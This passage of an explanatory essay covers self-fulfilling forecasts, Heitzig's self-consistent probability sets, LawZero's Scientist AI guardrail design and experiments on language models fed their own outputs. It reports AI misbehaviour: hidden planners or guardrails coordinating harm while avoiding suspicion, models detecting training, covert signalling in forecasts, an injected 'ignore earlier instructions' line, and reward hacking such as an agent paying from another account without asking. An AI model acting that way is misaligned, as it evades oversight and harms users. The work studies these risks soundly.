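### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig leaves the oracle's influence in place, since people consult oracles in order to act on the answers, but wants to remove its freedom to choose among several answers that would each come true. In the main example, a founder asks how likely her company is to succeed. Announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make that number correct, although 0.8 is unstable because a slightly different announcement would move the probability away from 0.8. An oracle that picks one of the three helps decide whether the company succeeds, and the founder's question gives it no basis for that choice.

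The oracle could report a set of probabilities instead. A natural requirement is that announcing the set should produce a probability inside it. But the set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 both meet this requirement and have no member in common, so there is no single smallest set for the oracle to report. The set of all probabilities always meets the requirement, but it gives the founder no information.

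Heitzig's stricter requirement allows for readers who narrow the answer down. Let f(C′) be the true probability of success if people adopt the set C′ as their answer. A set C is strongly self-consistent if

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

This means that C contains exactly the results of narrowing it down to each of its subsets, including the empty set, which stands for no answer. The Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest such set exists, because enlarging C can only add reactions to the right-hand side. The oracle reports this smallest set.

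In simple cases, we can build the set from below, starting with no answer and adding each risk that results. For the central bank with the 20% cutoff, giving no answer leads to a 30% risk. Announcing 30% triggers the loan and lowers the risk to 10%, so we add 10% to the set. Announcing 10% leads back to 30%. If the central bank sees both numbers, it either lends or doesn't, so the risk is again 10% or 30%. The answer is therefore the set {10%, 30%}, which is still correct after it is announced, even though no single forecast can be.

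For the banks with 0.2 + 0.5p, the same steps lead from 0.2 toward 0.4, as retraining did. Heitzig considers an oracle that may report only intervals. If people's reaction to an interval stays within the range of their reactions to the numbers in it, Heitzig shows that the oracle's answer runs from the no-answer baseline to the fixed point that these steps approach. For the banks, that is the interval from 0.2 to 0.4.

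### What the set costs

Heitzig assumes that the founder has a 40% chance of success if she hears no answer, and that vague answers unsettle her. The smallest set contains all values from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus a few isolated values up to 0.40. It omits 0.8 and 0.9 because the steps begin at 0.4 and lead downward. Heitzig also offers an even-handed version that must include every self-fulfilling number. That version gives the range 0.10 to 0.90, which is too wide to be very informative. If the founder hears that range, her chance of success is about 41%.

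The construction leaves the choice to the oracle's designers instead of the oracle. They must decide between the smallest set and the even-handed one, which Heitzig calls a real modelling decision. They must also define what counts as giving no answer, because this can change the set. If silence had left the founder with an 85% chance, the smallest set would have been between 0.85 and 0.90. Still, designers can state these rules in advance and others can audit them, which is harder with whatever a neural network uses to pick among fixed points.

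The prediction still influences the failure rate. If depositors read "20% to 40%" and act on the midpoint, the rate rises to 35%, and if they act on the worst case, it rises to 40%. Both figures are within the reported range but higher than the 30% that follows a counterfactual answer.

Finding the set is also difficult in practice, because the oracle must estimate how people would react to many answers it never gives, while the available data cover only their reactions to the one it gives. Heitzig proposes training a network only to predict these reactions accurately, and using a separate search to find the set. It is still an open question how to train the network on answers that nobody has announced, and the proposal so far rests on proofs and worked examples rather than experiments with trained systems.

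| | Counterfactual oracle | Joint scoring | Smallest self-consistent set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer for the banks with 0.2 + 0.5p | 20% | A probability for each level of withdrawals | 20% to 40% |
| Answer for the bank with the lending cutoff | 30% | 30% without a loan, 10% with one | 10% or 30% |
| Accuracy after people read it | Wrong if they react | Correct for the action taken | Correct, but may be vague |
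| Influence on events | Remains, but earns no reward | Remains through the decision, but brings no advantage | Remains |
| What settles the answer | What would happen if nobody read it | The true effect of each action | A rule fixed in advance |

In the lending cutoff case, the best design depends on who is asking. Joint scoring is best for the central bank because it also reveals that a loan would work. A depositor can't make the loan and wants a single figure for the risk after the announcement, but no design can provide one.

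## What does statelessness add to the Scientist AI design?

Counterfactual oracles and joint scoring change how live forecasts are scored, while the Scientist AI does not score them. Bengio and colleagues train its predictor on a fixed dataset and leave every decision about what to publish to separate code. The predictor is also stateless. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a magazine article from November 2026, mentions that the system has "no memory of its own" alongside its lack of goals, which suggests that statelessness is much more important than it is in the technical argument.

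### From raw text to a published number

The design first rewrites raw text as statements that are either true or false. Measurements, proven theorems and program outputs count as facts. Everything else becomes a record that somebody said something at a certain time and place, so if a website claims that the Earth is flat, the dataset records that the website made the claim. Bengio and colleagues call this contextualization. They hope it will let the predictor learn from people's writing without picking up their aims.

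Next comes training. A prior P₀ spreads probability over many possible causal models of the world, and conditioning it on the dataset Dₙ of n records gives the Bayesian posterior:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Training minimises an objective J that is zero only if the predictor Q agrees with Pₙ on every query. Whenever somebody has claimed X, the system must include "X is true" among the possible explanations, so Q has to learn how likely claims are to be true as well as how likely people are to make them. Bengio and colleagues specify these requirements, but they don't give a finished algorithm for contextualization or fully define a J that has the required property.

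In the last stage, the scaffold uses the predictor as a guardrail to determine whether to publish Q's answer. The predictor estimates how much more likely a harm named by the designers would become if the scaffold published the answer than if it published nothing. If the increase reaches a threshold α, the scaffold withholds the answer. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether a procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. Q estimates a 55% chance that it would, then a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the scaffold returns no prediction.

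### Training without regard to effects

A footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup could predict that Brazil will lose, then make the prediction accurate by throwing the game. LawZero uses this example to explain consequence invariance, which requires that the objective, the rule for updating the weights and the rule for choosing which saved version to keep never favour a predictor because of what its answers bring about. This applies to predicted effects as well as observed ones. Training may still penalise Q for being wrong about the effects of a forecast, so Q can learn to forecast its own influence.

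Formally, the condition is a symmetry. If two futures follow from the same past and are equally likely under the prior, and we swap them throughout the problem, training should treat the swapped predictor exactly as it treated the original. An objective that favoured predictors for bringing about one of the futures would break this symmetry, because the swap would reverse which predictors it favoured.

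An example from Bengio and colleagues shows why a stateless predictor needs such a condition. A counter moves along a number line, one step left or right at a time. Before each step, a forecaster publishes the probability that the counter will move right. If the forecast is between 25% and 75%, the counter moves right with exactly that probability, so every forecast in that range is correct.

Suppose the forecaster announces 75% whenever the counter is below 10, 25% whenever it is above 10, and 50% at 10. It has no memory and its forecasts are always correct, but in the long run the counter spends about 93% of its time within two steps of 10. This works like the heater example, with the counter's position in place of the room's temperature. Requiring a forecaster to be stateless and accurate therefore doesn't prevent it from following this rule.

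Consequence invariance does exclude this rule. Left and right are interchangeable in this world, so the forecast of a move right from 5 must equal the forecast of a move left from −5. But the rule gives 75% for the first and 25% for the second.

Bengio and colleagues point out gaps in this protection. The condition permits a rule that pulls the counter toward 0, because that rule treats left and right alike. More generally, the condition protects only where the world has suitable symmetries. A bank's failure is seldom exactly as likely as its survival, so simply swapping the two outcomes is usually not a symmetry, and protection there depends on subtler symmetries or on the informal ban. The formal condition is also hard to check from a predictor's behaviour, and its relation to the informal one is still partly unresolved.

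### Who picks the forecast?

If a forecaster has published a 60% risk of failure, the forecast is evidence that the bank's figures were already bad, and it will also cause withdrawals. Someone who learns of the forecast should take both into account, but a forecaster considering what would happen if it published 60% should count only the withdrawals, because publishing a number can't change this morning's reserves. Bengio and colleagues write the second case as do(answer = q), meaning that the published answer is set to q from outside. Setting the answer this way may change Q's predictions about the future but not its estimates of the past. Heitzig points out that the distinction matters only if the predictor models the process that generates its own reports.

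For each hypothetical answer q, Q can then estimate the probability that would follow. This gives it an estimate of the reaction function. A published forecast is consistent if

q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q))

which is the fixed-point condition with Q's estimate in place of the true reaction. For the banks that fail with probability 0.2 + 0.5p, an accurate Q leaves only 40%. For the event that has a 2% chance after a low forecast and a 70% chance after a high one, both numbers pass.

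The scaffold chooses between the two forecasts, using criteria that must be explicit and that people must be able to audit. One acceptable criterion is to prefer the forecast with the lower predicted probability of harm, so if the event is a bank failure, the scaffold would publish 2%. In their earlier overview, Fornasiere and colleagues suggested choosing without regard to consequences, for example by picking the forecast that "commits the least about the future". If that means the less certain forecast, the scaffold would publish 70%, and the bank would probably fail. The scaffold wouldn't be steering toward that outcome, but its choice would still influence it.

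Sometimes no forecast is consistent, and the scaffold may then publish the one that comes closest. This choice can determine whether a bank gets a loan, even though the scaffold selects only for accuracy. In the central bank example, the loan cuts the risk of failure from 30% to 10%. If the central bank lends at forecasts of 20% or more, the closest whole percentage is 20%, so the bank gets the loan and the forecast is ten points too high. If it lends only at 21% or more, the closest is still 20%, but the bank gets no loan and the forecast is ten points too low.

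Under the causal test of agency, a scaffold that picks the less harmful forecast is steering, because it would choose differently if the forecasts had different effects. Bengio and colleagues accept this. They want the steering to happen in code that people can read rather than in the learned weights. But the code relies on Q's estimates of how people would react to forecasts that nobody has published, and Fornasiere and colleagues say that answering such questions accurately is an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest staging small cases in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data.

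### The safety bound

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a set limit, compared with never publishing anything. The log-odds of an event with probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). They prove that at every step of training

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

If all the predictors that random starting weights could produce are sorted into narrow bands by their value of J, R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band. C_bad is an upper limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous fraction of any band. In an invented example, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band and training multiplies that fraction by at most a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

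Training gives each band some probability, and the dangerous share within each band is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall dangerous share is an average across the bands, so it can't exceed that limit either. How much this guarantees depends on how small the two factors are, and nobody can calculate either in practice. A search could refute the claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but it couldn't establish the claim by finding none.

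Consequence invariance is the reason to expect a small C_bad, because training then does not directly favour dangerous predictors. It could still favour them by accident if they share a feature that training rewards for other reasons.

The case for a small R_shell is more open to dispute. According to one participant's summary in a discussion of the forum post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, the best model of the data will probably be a consequentialist, meaning a system that chooses outputs for their effects, because such systems are more general than collections of rules of thumb. If that is right, dangerous predictors could be common in the low-loss bands that training is supposed to reach, even if they are rare among random networks.

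Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden planner would either show up in the system's explanations or make coordinated errors that J penalises. This goes further than the usual defence of training on old records, where a hidden planner can match every record and still misbehave later. Such a planner could not bring J to zero, because J is zero only for a predictor that agrees with Pₙ on every query, including queries about future harm. The reply is strong if developers can build such a J, but there is serious doubt that they can, because J would have to detect errors on questions whose answers nobody yet knows.

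### Where statelessness comes in

Bengio and colleagues include statelessness in their definition of a predictor, but they give it only one sentence in the safety argument. After explaining consequence invariance, they call statelessness "a further mitigation" against strategies that need a persistent state across queries. They don't list it among the four ingredients of the full safety case.

The best argument for statelessness is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that serves as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The guardrail would have to misjudge 10,000 turns as safe for the chatbot to gradually harm 100 healthy users, with 100 critical turns in each conversation. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10^−20,000.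 A predictor with no record of earlier turns would seem even less likely to sustain such a pattern of errors.

But the errors need not be independent. A network answers every query with the same weights, so one flaw can produce all 10,000 errors. For instance, the network might underestimate the risk of anything written in a warm, reassuring tone. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and Bengio and colleagues warn that their more detailed estimate of rarity can fail if harmful errors lie along directions in which many networks with similar loss differ. We can therefore infer little about real networks from the figure of 10^−20,000.

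Statelessness doesn't prevent this kind of coordination, because the flaw is in the weights and is present each time the model runs. It does prevent coordination that depends on events after training that don't appear in the query. Suppose a malicious guardrail were disposed to let the chatbot harm one patient at each clinic, to avoid suspicion. If each query contains a single conversation and no record of the others, the guardrail has no information about which clinics already have a victim. It could approximate the plan with a fixed rule, such as harming only patients whose names begin with a certain letter, but it couldn't adjust when the plan went wrong.

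Statelessness restricts strategies that must adapt, but it helps less against a steerer that behaves well only in training. The only experimental paper listed on LawZero's research page as of late November 2026 found that models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity at a particular sentence, often with perfect accuracy. With examples in the prompt, the models could also learn to distinguish dropout, which switches off parts of a network, from random noise. Developers have used dropout during training, so LawZero discusses whether a model could use it to recognise training. A model would need no memory of earlier queries to do this. The experiments tested ordinary language models, not the Scientist AI predictor, and did not test consequence invariance.

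Statelessness can also make it harder for the guardrail to limit risk. Suppose each published answer adds 0.05 to the log-odds of some harm, just below the guardrail's threshold, and these increases accumulate. One answer raises a risk of 0.1% to about 0.105%, but a hundred raise it to about 13%, even though the guardrail approved each one. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem, and their safety case separately assumes that even the ideal posterior stays within the limit over the whole period of use. They suggest a running risk budget as one solution and allow the scaffold to include past queries in the guardrail's context. Both require a record that lasts between queries, and if the predictor can read that record, it regains some of the memory that statelessness was meant to remove.

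### How the past gets back in

| Route | Does it supply memory? | Does it select for effects? |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier answers shape the text of later queries | Yes | No |
| Observed results enter a later dataset | Yes | Not directly, but self-confirming forecasts can persist |
| The scaffold keeps records | Yes | Only if it adjusts itself according to results |
| People keep the designs whose results they like | Yes, in the design itself | Yes |

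**Text in the query.** Contextualization turns returning text into a record of what somebody wrote, so an instruction to ignore earlier instructions is no longer a command for Q to follow. This is a sensible defence against hostile instructions, but it doesn't remove the information in the text. If the system used an even percentage in yesterday's forecast to signal "red", a record that it forecast 6% still carries the signal. Consequence invariance is the better defence here, because training that never rewards later effects gives Q no incentive to learn the code. Information that is useful for prediction, such as the bank's reserves, returns in any case, and Bengio and colleagues don't try to stop it.

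**Later datasets.** Q's published answers can't have influenced anything in Dₙ, but their observed results may enter the dataset for the next run. Bengio and colleagues respond that the current run gives Q no credit for influencing those results.

This answer is sound within a single run, but a self-fulfilling forecast can still persist by drift over several runs, as it does under ordinary retraining. For example, if the scaffold publishes 70% for the event with two fixed points, the next dataset will support that forecast.

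Treating forecasts as interventions helps if the records state which forecast people had read. The next predictor can then learn that the event happens 70% of the time after a 70% forecast, without concluding that it would happen as often after any other forecast. But if every forecast so far has been 70%, the data don't show how often the event would happen after a low one. The staged examples that Bengio and colleagues suggest could supply some of that evidence, provided people react to them as they do to real forecasts.

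**The scaffold's records.** A scaffold may search databases, call other programs and save what it finds. Bengio and colleagues allow Q to receive the results as information for the current query, but they require any learned component that selects these calls to aim at a lower J, not at effects in the world. If a scaffold kept a log of which questions had led to profitable decisions and asked more questions like them, it would have both memory and selection, even if Q's weights never changed.

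A scaffold can also have a goal from the start. In an interview recorded in April 2026, Bengio told Wiblin that one can turn an honest predictor into an agent by asking it how likely each action is to achieve a user's goal and a safety goal. Such a system plans, and its records would let it continue a plan from one day to the next. Bengio and colleagues say that its goals and actions would at least be visible in the scaffold. They leave the safety of such agents for later work.

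Under the Scientist AI design, developers may not choose among saved versions of a predictor by how well each one did after release. This rules out the newspaper's method of picking a forecaster, as well as the population-based selection that taught simulated learners to exploit their influence. In their introduction, Bengio and colleagues state the ban broadly enough to cover outcomes that shape the selection of future predictors, but the formal requirement covers only the objective, the updates and the choice of saved versions within a training process. It doesn't cover a company that drops a design after a bad year, or customers who switch to a rival guardrail because it blocks fewer of their requests.

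The bound suggests, roughly, that one round of choosing among predictors can add little risk if dangerous ones really are rare. For example, if the chance that any one training run produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million, and a company trains twenty and keeps its favourite, the chance that the favourite is dangerous is at most twenty in a million, whatever the company's reason for choosing it.

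Repeated rounds are different if each new set of designs builds on the last winner. After five rounds with twenty variants each, there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible lines of descent, so the same calculation no longer gives a useful limit. This doesn't make danger likely, but the proof doesn't protect against this kind of selection. Statelessness doesn't either, because the design people chose to keep preserves the results of earlier designs.

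### What the proof leaves out

The guarantee concerns only hidden goals in the predictor. It does not cover deliberate misuse, hostile queries, mistakes from too little data or computing power, or a prior or dataset engineered to produce harmful forecasts. LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, and says the team has proposed experiments to test those assumptions. One possible test is to fine-tune an existing language model on contextualized data, although the full design starts from random weights.

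Published criticism is still fairly general. Wiblin reports doubts that the approach would hold up technically in practice, or arrive in time to matter given how quickly frontier models are advancing. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant. *AI Safety* (2026) regards the predictor as a useful component but recommends adding controls that are partly independent of it. This seems wise, because the design uses the same predictor to answer questions and to judge whether its answers are safe, so one error could affect both.

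Bengio and colleagues also prove their result for a single predictor and leave groups of interacting predictors to future work. Suppose a dangerous recipe has two halves, and a user asks two companies' systems for one half each. Each guardrail compares releasing its own half with releasing nothing, and may reasonably estimate that the difference is small. If one company received both requests, its scaffold could log them and detect the connection, but when the requests go to two companies, only the user has a record of both.

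## What do language models do when their outputs return as inputs?

When someone chats with a language model, ordinary software keeps the transcript. The model takes a text and gives a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model's weights stay the same throughout, so the conversation can continue only because the software sends the whole transcript again with each new message. If someone edited the transcript so that the model's first answer was "Lyon" instead of "Paris", the model would carry on from "Lyon", since it has no other record of its answer. Companies often store some of the intermediate calculations to save time, but the model could recompute these from the transcript.

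A file can also carry information from a model's past into a later session. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a folder of files that the company's model, Claude, can write in one session and read in another. A web page can do the same by accident. Pan (2026), in *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, recounts how a user posted the instructions of Microsoft's chatbot Sydney on Twitter. In a later conversation with the same user, Sydney retrieved the tweet and became hostile.

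### Where could a goal come from?

If a language model acts as though it has a goal when its outputs return as inputs, that behavior may come from imitation, from training by reward or from the feedback loop itself.

The text that language models learn from contains a lot of goal-directed behaviour, because people wrote it while trying to win games, fix programs or sell things. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) point out in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* that a model that can predict a chess grandmaster's moves can also play chess, if software makes each move it predicts. Training a model to predict in this way is consequence-blind, but the resulting model can still pass the causal test of agency. If the position changed so that a different move would win, the grandmaster would play that move, and an accurate model would predict it.

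Developers then usually train the model further with rewards. The loop is the hardest of the three sources to isolate because most of the language models in the experiments below had already had both kinds of training, and many also received a goal in the prompt.

### Why imitated agents play badly

Feeding a predictor its own outputs can make it a worse agent than the people it imitates. Douglas and colleagues describe two causes, and neither goes away with a larger model or more data of the same kind.

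Language models can fall into the auto-suggestive delusion, which earlier researchers had identified. Suppose a trader with private information always buys before a price rises and sells before it falls, so every trade in the records makes a profit. A model that sees only the trades can't tell which way the price will go, so it picks "buy" or "sell" at random. It then finds "buy" in its input and predicts a profit, because in the records a purchase always led to one. The model treats its own action as evidence about the past, a mistake that the Scientist AI design tries to avoid by treating published answers as interventions. Likewise, a language model that guesses that somebody called Maxwell wrote a paper may then treat that guess as fact.

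The other reason is that the model chooses each move as if its later moves will be as poor as those in its training data. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence and illustrate it with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses. If the training data come from players who choose at random, an eighth of all games start with a diamond and win, and a quarter start with a heart and win. A model asked for the first move of a winning game therefore picks a heart two times out of three. But it would have won every game it started with a diamond, because the only winning continuation is two more diamonds.

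Retraining the model on its own games corrects this. Each time, the developers record the games with their results and again ask for a winning game:

| Player | Chance of starting with a diamond | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Random players in the data | 50% | 37.5% |
| Model trained on them | 33% | 67% |
| After one round of retraining | 50% | 75% |
| After two rounds | 67% | 83% |

The odds of starting with a diamond double each round. Douglas and colleagues proved that such retraining approaches the best possible policy in any finite decision process with a fixed number of steps, provided that the original players had some chance of making every move. But the improvement depends on asking the model for a win, because the returning games show it how well it plays but the request supplies the goal. If the developers retrained the model on all its games and then asked for a typical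 one, it would go on playing as before.

The experiments support the first half of this theory better than the second. In one, a small network imitated experts who knew the code of a padlock with 15 switches. Five digits of the code changed from game to game and were hidden from the network, so it predicted that the lock would open after moves that were only guesses. Retraining on its own attempts cut a measure of this false confidence from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate rose only from 16% to 17%, so retraining had mainly corrected its predictions. In the other experiment, a network learned noughts and crosses from all 255,168 possible games. With a win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5, its average score when moving first against a random opponent rose from 0.71 to 0.83 after two rounds of retraining. The measure of incoherence fell at first but then rose above its starting value. This doesn't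 contradict the theory, which predicts a fall only in the long run, but the experiment doesn't show that better coherence caused the better play.

### Each tweet more engaging than the last

Pan's dissertation includes experiments from 2024 in which language models pursue a stated goal through repeated feedback. The models, such as GPT-4, are now several generations old. Pan calls it "in-context reward hacking" when the feedback loop brings a system closer to its stated goal but also increases harmful side effects, without any change to the weights.

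In the best-known experiment, GPT-4 wrote tweets about 100 news stories in the style of four news organisations. At each turn, the prompt contained an earlier tweet and an instruction to write a more engaging one. GPT-3.5 chose the more engaging of the two, which went into the next prompt. Over 11 turns, the tweets became more engaging by GPT-3.5's standard and also more toxic, according to software that rates abusive language. The first tweet about a deadly crowd crush in Seoul asked for prayers. The last blamed the country's leaders and warned readers that their own city could be next. Average toxicity remained low, at around 0.1 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling GPT-4 to avoid toxic language reduced the rise but did not prevent it. Among three sizes of Claude 3, the larger models wrote more engaging and more toxic tweets.

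The goal here was in the prompt, and the readers' reactions may have contributed less than the description suggests. In a preliminary experiment with 80 combinations of topic and objective, GPT-4 was given its previous text and asked for a more engaging or more memorable version, without being told how anyone had reacted. The scores still tended to rise from turn to turn. Much of the escalation could therefore come from GPT-4 applying its own interpretation of "more engaging" 11 times.

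A second set of experiments gave models 144 tasks with simulated tools, such as a payment service, and made some of the tools fail. In one task, GPT-3.5 had to send money to a friend of the user. The account was short of funds, so the model tried to add money, failed, looked up the user's other accounts and paid from one of them without asking. As judged by GPT-4, the models broke more serious constraints after each further error. This may be partly because later errors come further into a task, when a model may be closer to doing something harmful anyway. But GPT-3.5 also committed more violations across the same tasks when Pan made the tools more likely to fail, which suggests that the errors themselves were partly responsible. The evidence that errors also made the models more helpful is weaker, because Pan's measure of helpfulness is a running total across tasks, so it can never fall.

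Developers now build such loops on purpose. Anthropic describes a loop in which one copy of Claude designs a web page and another scores and critiques it, for 5 to 15 rounds. The scores improved before levelling off, and the designs tended to become more complicated. Including the phrase "the best designs are museum quality" in the criteria pushed the pages toward a particular look, so here too the direction came at least partly from words a person had written.

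### Two thousand sessions and one repository

Programming agents can do a lot of work with no memory except what they have written down. These agents are language models in a scaffold that lets them run commands and edit files. In November 2025, Anthropic published a method for projects too long for a single session. The difficulty is that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before", as VentureBeat quotes the company. In this method, one agent sets up the project and a list of tasks. Coding agents then work through the list one feature at a time, and each leaves files describing the state of the project for the next.

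Starting afresh even helped one model. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up its work too early when it estimated that it was near the limit of its context, the text it can take in at once. Summarising the earlier conversation didn't solve this, but clearing it and starting a new session from a written handover did. The next model, Claude Opus 4.5, mostly didn't have the problem, so Anthropic dropped the resets.

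Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes the largest demonstration, from February 2026, in which 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. A short script restarted each agent whenever it finished a task, each time in a fresh container (a sealed-off working environment) and with no memory of earlier sessions. The agents shared a code repository. To claim a task, an agent put a small text file in a particular folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, the repository's software made the second choose again. No agent directed the others. Most picked the next obvious problem from the state of the code, much as the mud-building wasp chooses its next step from the state of its funnel. The agents also kept notes on their progress and on failed approaches.

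Nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, costing about $20,000, produced a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the Linux operating system for three types of processor. The average session generated about 70,000 tokens, while the finished program, at roughly ten tokens a line, is about a million tokens long. An average session could not have written out the whole program, so the work had to carry over between sessions through the repository. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who has created several widely used compilers, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. However, the programs it compiled ran slowly, and toward the end of the project, new features often broke old ones.

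The agents failed to coordinate when the repository gave them all the same cue. Compiling Linux was a single large task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's work. Carlini solved this by using an existing compiler for most of the files and the new one for a random selection, so different agents ran into different bugs.

The goal came from Carlini's prompt and tests. Carlini writes that the tests had to be nearly perfect, or Claude would solve the wrong problem. The agents could not get their compiler to produce small enough code for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, so it called an existing compiler for that stage. That let Linux start but defeated Carlini's aim of a compiler written from scratch.

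*Instant Software Factories* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in which one prompt sets up a group of scheduled agents. Some look for problems, others fix them, and others review the fixes. A manager assigns tasks, but like the other agents, it works through a shared board, which is the only memory kept between runs.

### What happens when nobody else can read the notes?

These projects show that models can use notes to continue long tasks, but nobody ran them again without the notes. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reports that comparison on a much smaller task. In each trial, four copies of a model received short arithmetic problems and a store where they could save and look up values. The prompt described the store as a convenience for the agent's own work and never mentioned other agents.

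Two of the four problems depended on each other. One agent had to add up the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and another the digits of 659838, which gives 39. Both had to report the product, 1326, but neither knew the other's number. Each agent could get the answer only by looking up the sum its partner had saved.

GPT-6 Astra, one of nine models in the study, nearly always succeeded. The researchers then gave each agent a private store without changing the prompt. In another variation, they removed an instruction to "check your workspace again before submitting". A second researcher in the same group independently rebuilt the set-up. The table gives both sets of results for GPT-6 Astra, out of 50 trials each.

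| Store | Told to check again? | Trials in which a partner saved a value | Trials in which both got the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Yes | 50 and 50 | 49 and 47 |
| Shared | No | 28 and 23 | 1 and 0 |
| Private | Yes | 50 and 50 | 0 and 0 |
| Private | No | 27 and 20 | 0 and 0 |

Making the store private ended the joint successes, which shows that the agents had been relying on each other's notes. But it had almost no effect on how often they wrote, which is strong evidence that the writing did not depend on whether others could read it. With private stores, the agents that had been told to check again listed and reread their notes more often than before, looking for a value that never appeared. The agents evidently kept notes for their own use, and sharing the store made those notes useful to others. Because the prompt didn't distinguish the two kinds of store, the result doesn't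 show what the agents would have done if they had known which kind they were using.

The instruction to check again mattered because all of the agents with interdependent problems looked at the store at the start, when it was empty. Without the instruction, no GPT-6 Astra agent listed the store's contents again after its partner had saved something. The other models differed mainly in whether they saved anything to the store. Gemini 3.7 Flash never saved its half in 100 trials of the original set-up, so its agents had nothing to find. When the researchers put the missing values into the store beforehand, the model succeeded in all 50 trials of both versions.

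Earlier, having to learn matching ways to write and read a code seemed a serious obstacle to using the world as memory. This is less of a problem for language models, which already share a code in ordinary language. The arithmetic problems named the two halves, so agents saved and looked up values under those names. When the second researcher changed the wording and let the agents choose their own labels, copies of GPT-5 nano often picked the same generic ones, such as "temp", and overwrote each other's notes. They read another agent's value in 17 of 50 trials, mostly by accident, and never got the joint answer.

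The models' written reasoning gives little sign that they thought about other agents. Of the 381 agents that read a value from another agent, 21 mentioned another worker, process or person, and none of these 21 was a copy of GPT-6 Astra. Written reasoning does not always show why a model acts, but here it is consistent with the result for private stores.

### Attractors without an evident goal

Repeated generation can also move a text steadily in a direction nobody asked for. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) tested six language models on a version of the children's game, in which a message changes as each player whispers it to the next. Each call received a text and an instruction to rephrase it, continue it or take inspiration from it, and the output became the text for the next call. The chains started from 20 human-written texts, and each was run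 five times for 50 steps.

For each property of the text, such as its length or toxicity, they fitted a straight line:

final value = I + s × initial value

If s lies between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads toward I / (1 − s) from any starting value. The banks' forecasts reached 40% by the same calculation, with I = 0.2 and s = 0.5. The researchers call 1 − s the strength of the attractor. They found an attractor for every combination of model, task and property. Toxicity quickly fell to nearly zero. Attractors were strongest when the model continued the text and weakest when it rephrased it, presumably because a looser instruction lets the model's own tendencies affect the output more.

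The first output was often a poor guide to the later ones. When asked to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B produced less toxic writing than Llama3-8B after one step, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's was much less toxic. Some models made texts longer over time and others made them shorter.

A small bias at each step, added up over the chain, explains the drift more simply than a goal of cleaning up the texts, though the final texts alone might suggest such a goal. Each prompt contained only an instruction and a text, with no indication that the output would go to another model. For two of the models, Perez and colleagues compared versions before and after the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and the fine-tuning seemed to strengthen the pull toward low toxicity. The developers wanted polite answers, so their goal helped shape the drift, even though they were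 judging single answers and not chains of 50.

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's behaviour and safety, described conversations between copies of the model that drifted toward spiritual themes. The company called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor. Some other companies' models show a similar pattern. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), a judge model sorted dialogues into six phases, the last two being spiritual convergence and a stage in which messages shrink to symbols. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and one model each from the Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families reached these phases in the first half of the dialogue and stayed there. Other dialogues never reached them. The judge was also Claude Sonnet 4.5, so how it classifies text as spiritual may have affected the result.

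It's not clear why this happens. One plausible explanation is that each reply is slightly warmer and more agreeable than the last, so two copies talking to each other amplify a habit that would be barely noticeable in a conversation with a person. Even if such dialogues returned to the same themes after an interruption, that would be no better evidence of a goal than the ball's return to the bottom of the bowl.

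### Which experiments tested for agency?

Few of these experiments changed the effects of the model's outputs or blocked those effects from returning as inputs, which are the two parts of the causal test.

| Experiment | Source of the goal | Was the return path cut? | Did the effects of outputs change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padlock and noughts and crosses | Request for a winning game | Yes: results before and after retraining | No |
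| Tweets | Request for a more engaging tweet | Partly: first drafts for comparison | No |
| Simulated tools | The user's request | No | Yes: errors blocked some actions |
| C compiler | Prompt and tests | No | Not under controlled conditions |
| Shared store | Arithmetic problem | Yes: private stores | No |
| Telephone game | None for the chain as a whole | Partly: first outputs for comparison | No |
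| Conversations between copies | None evident | No | No |

The model comes closest to passing the first part of the test in the experiment with simulated tools. When a payment failed, it found another action that would achieve the same result, as a system would if it chose actions for their effects. Under the earlier classification this is planning, although the user supplied the goal and the transcript served as the memory of what had failed. The model presumably learned to pursue goals it is given through imitation, training by reward or both, and the experiment can't separate these.

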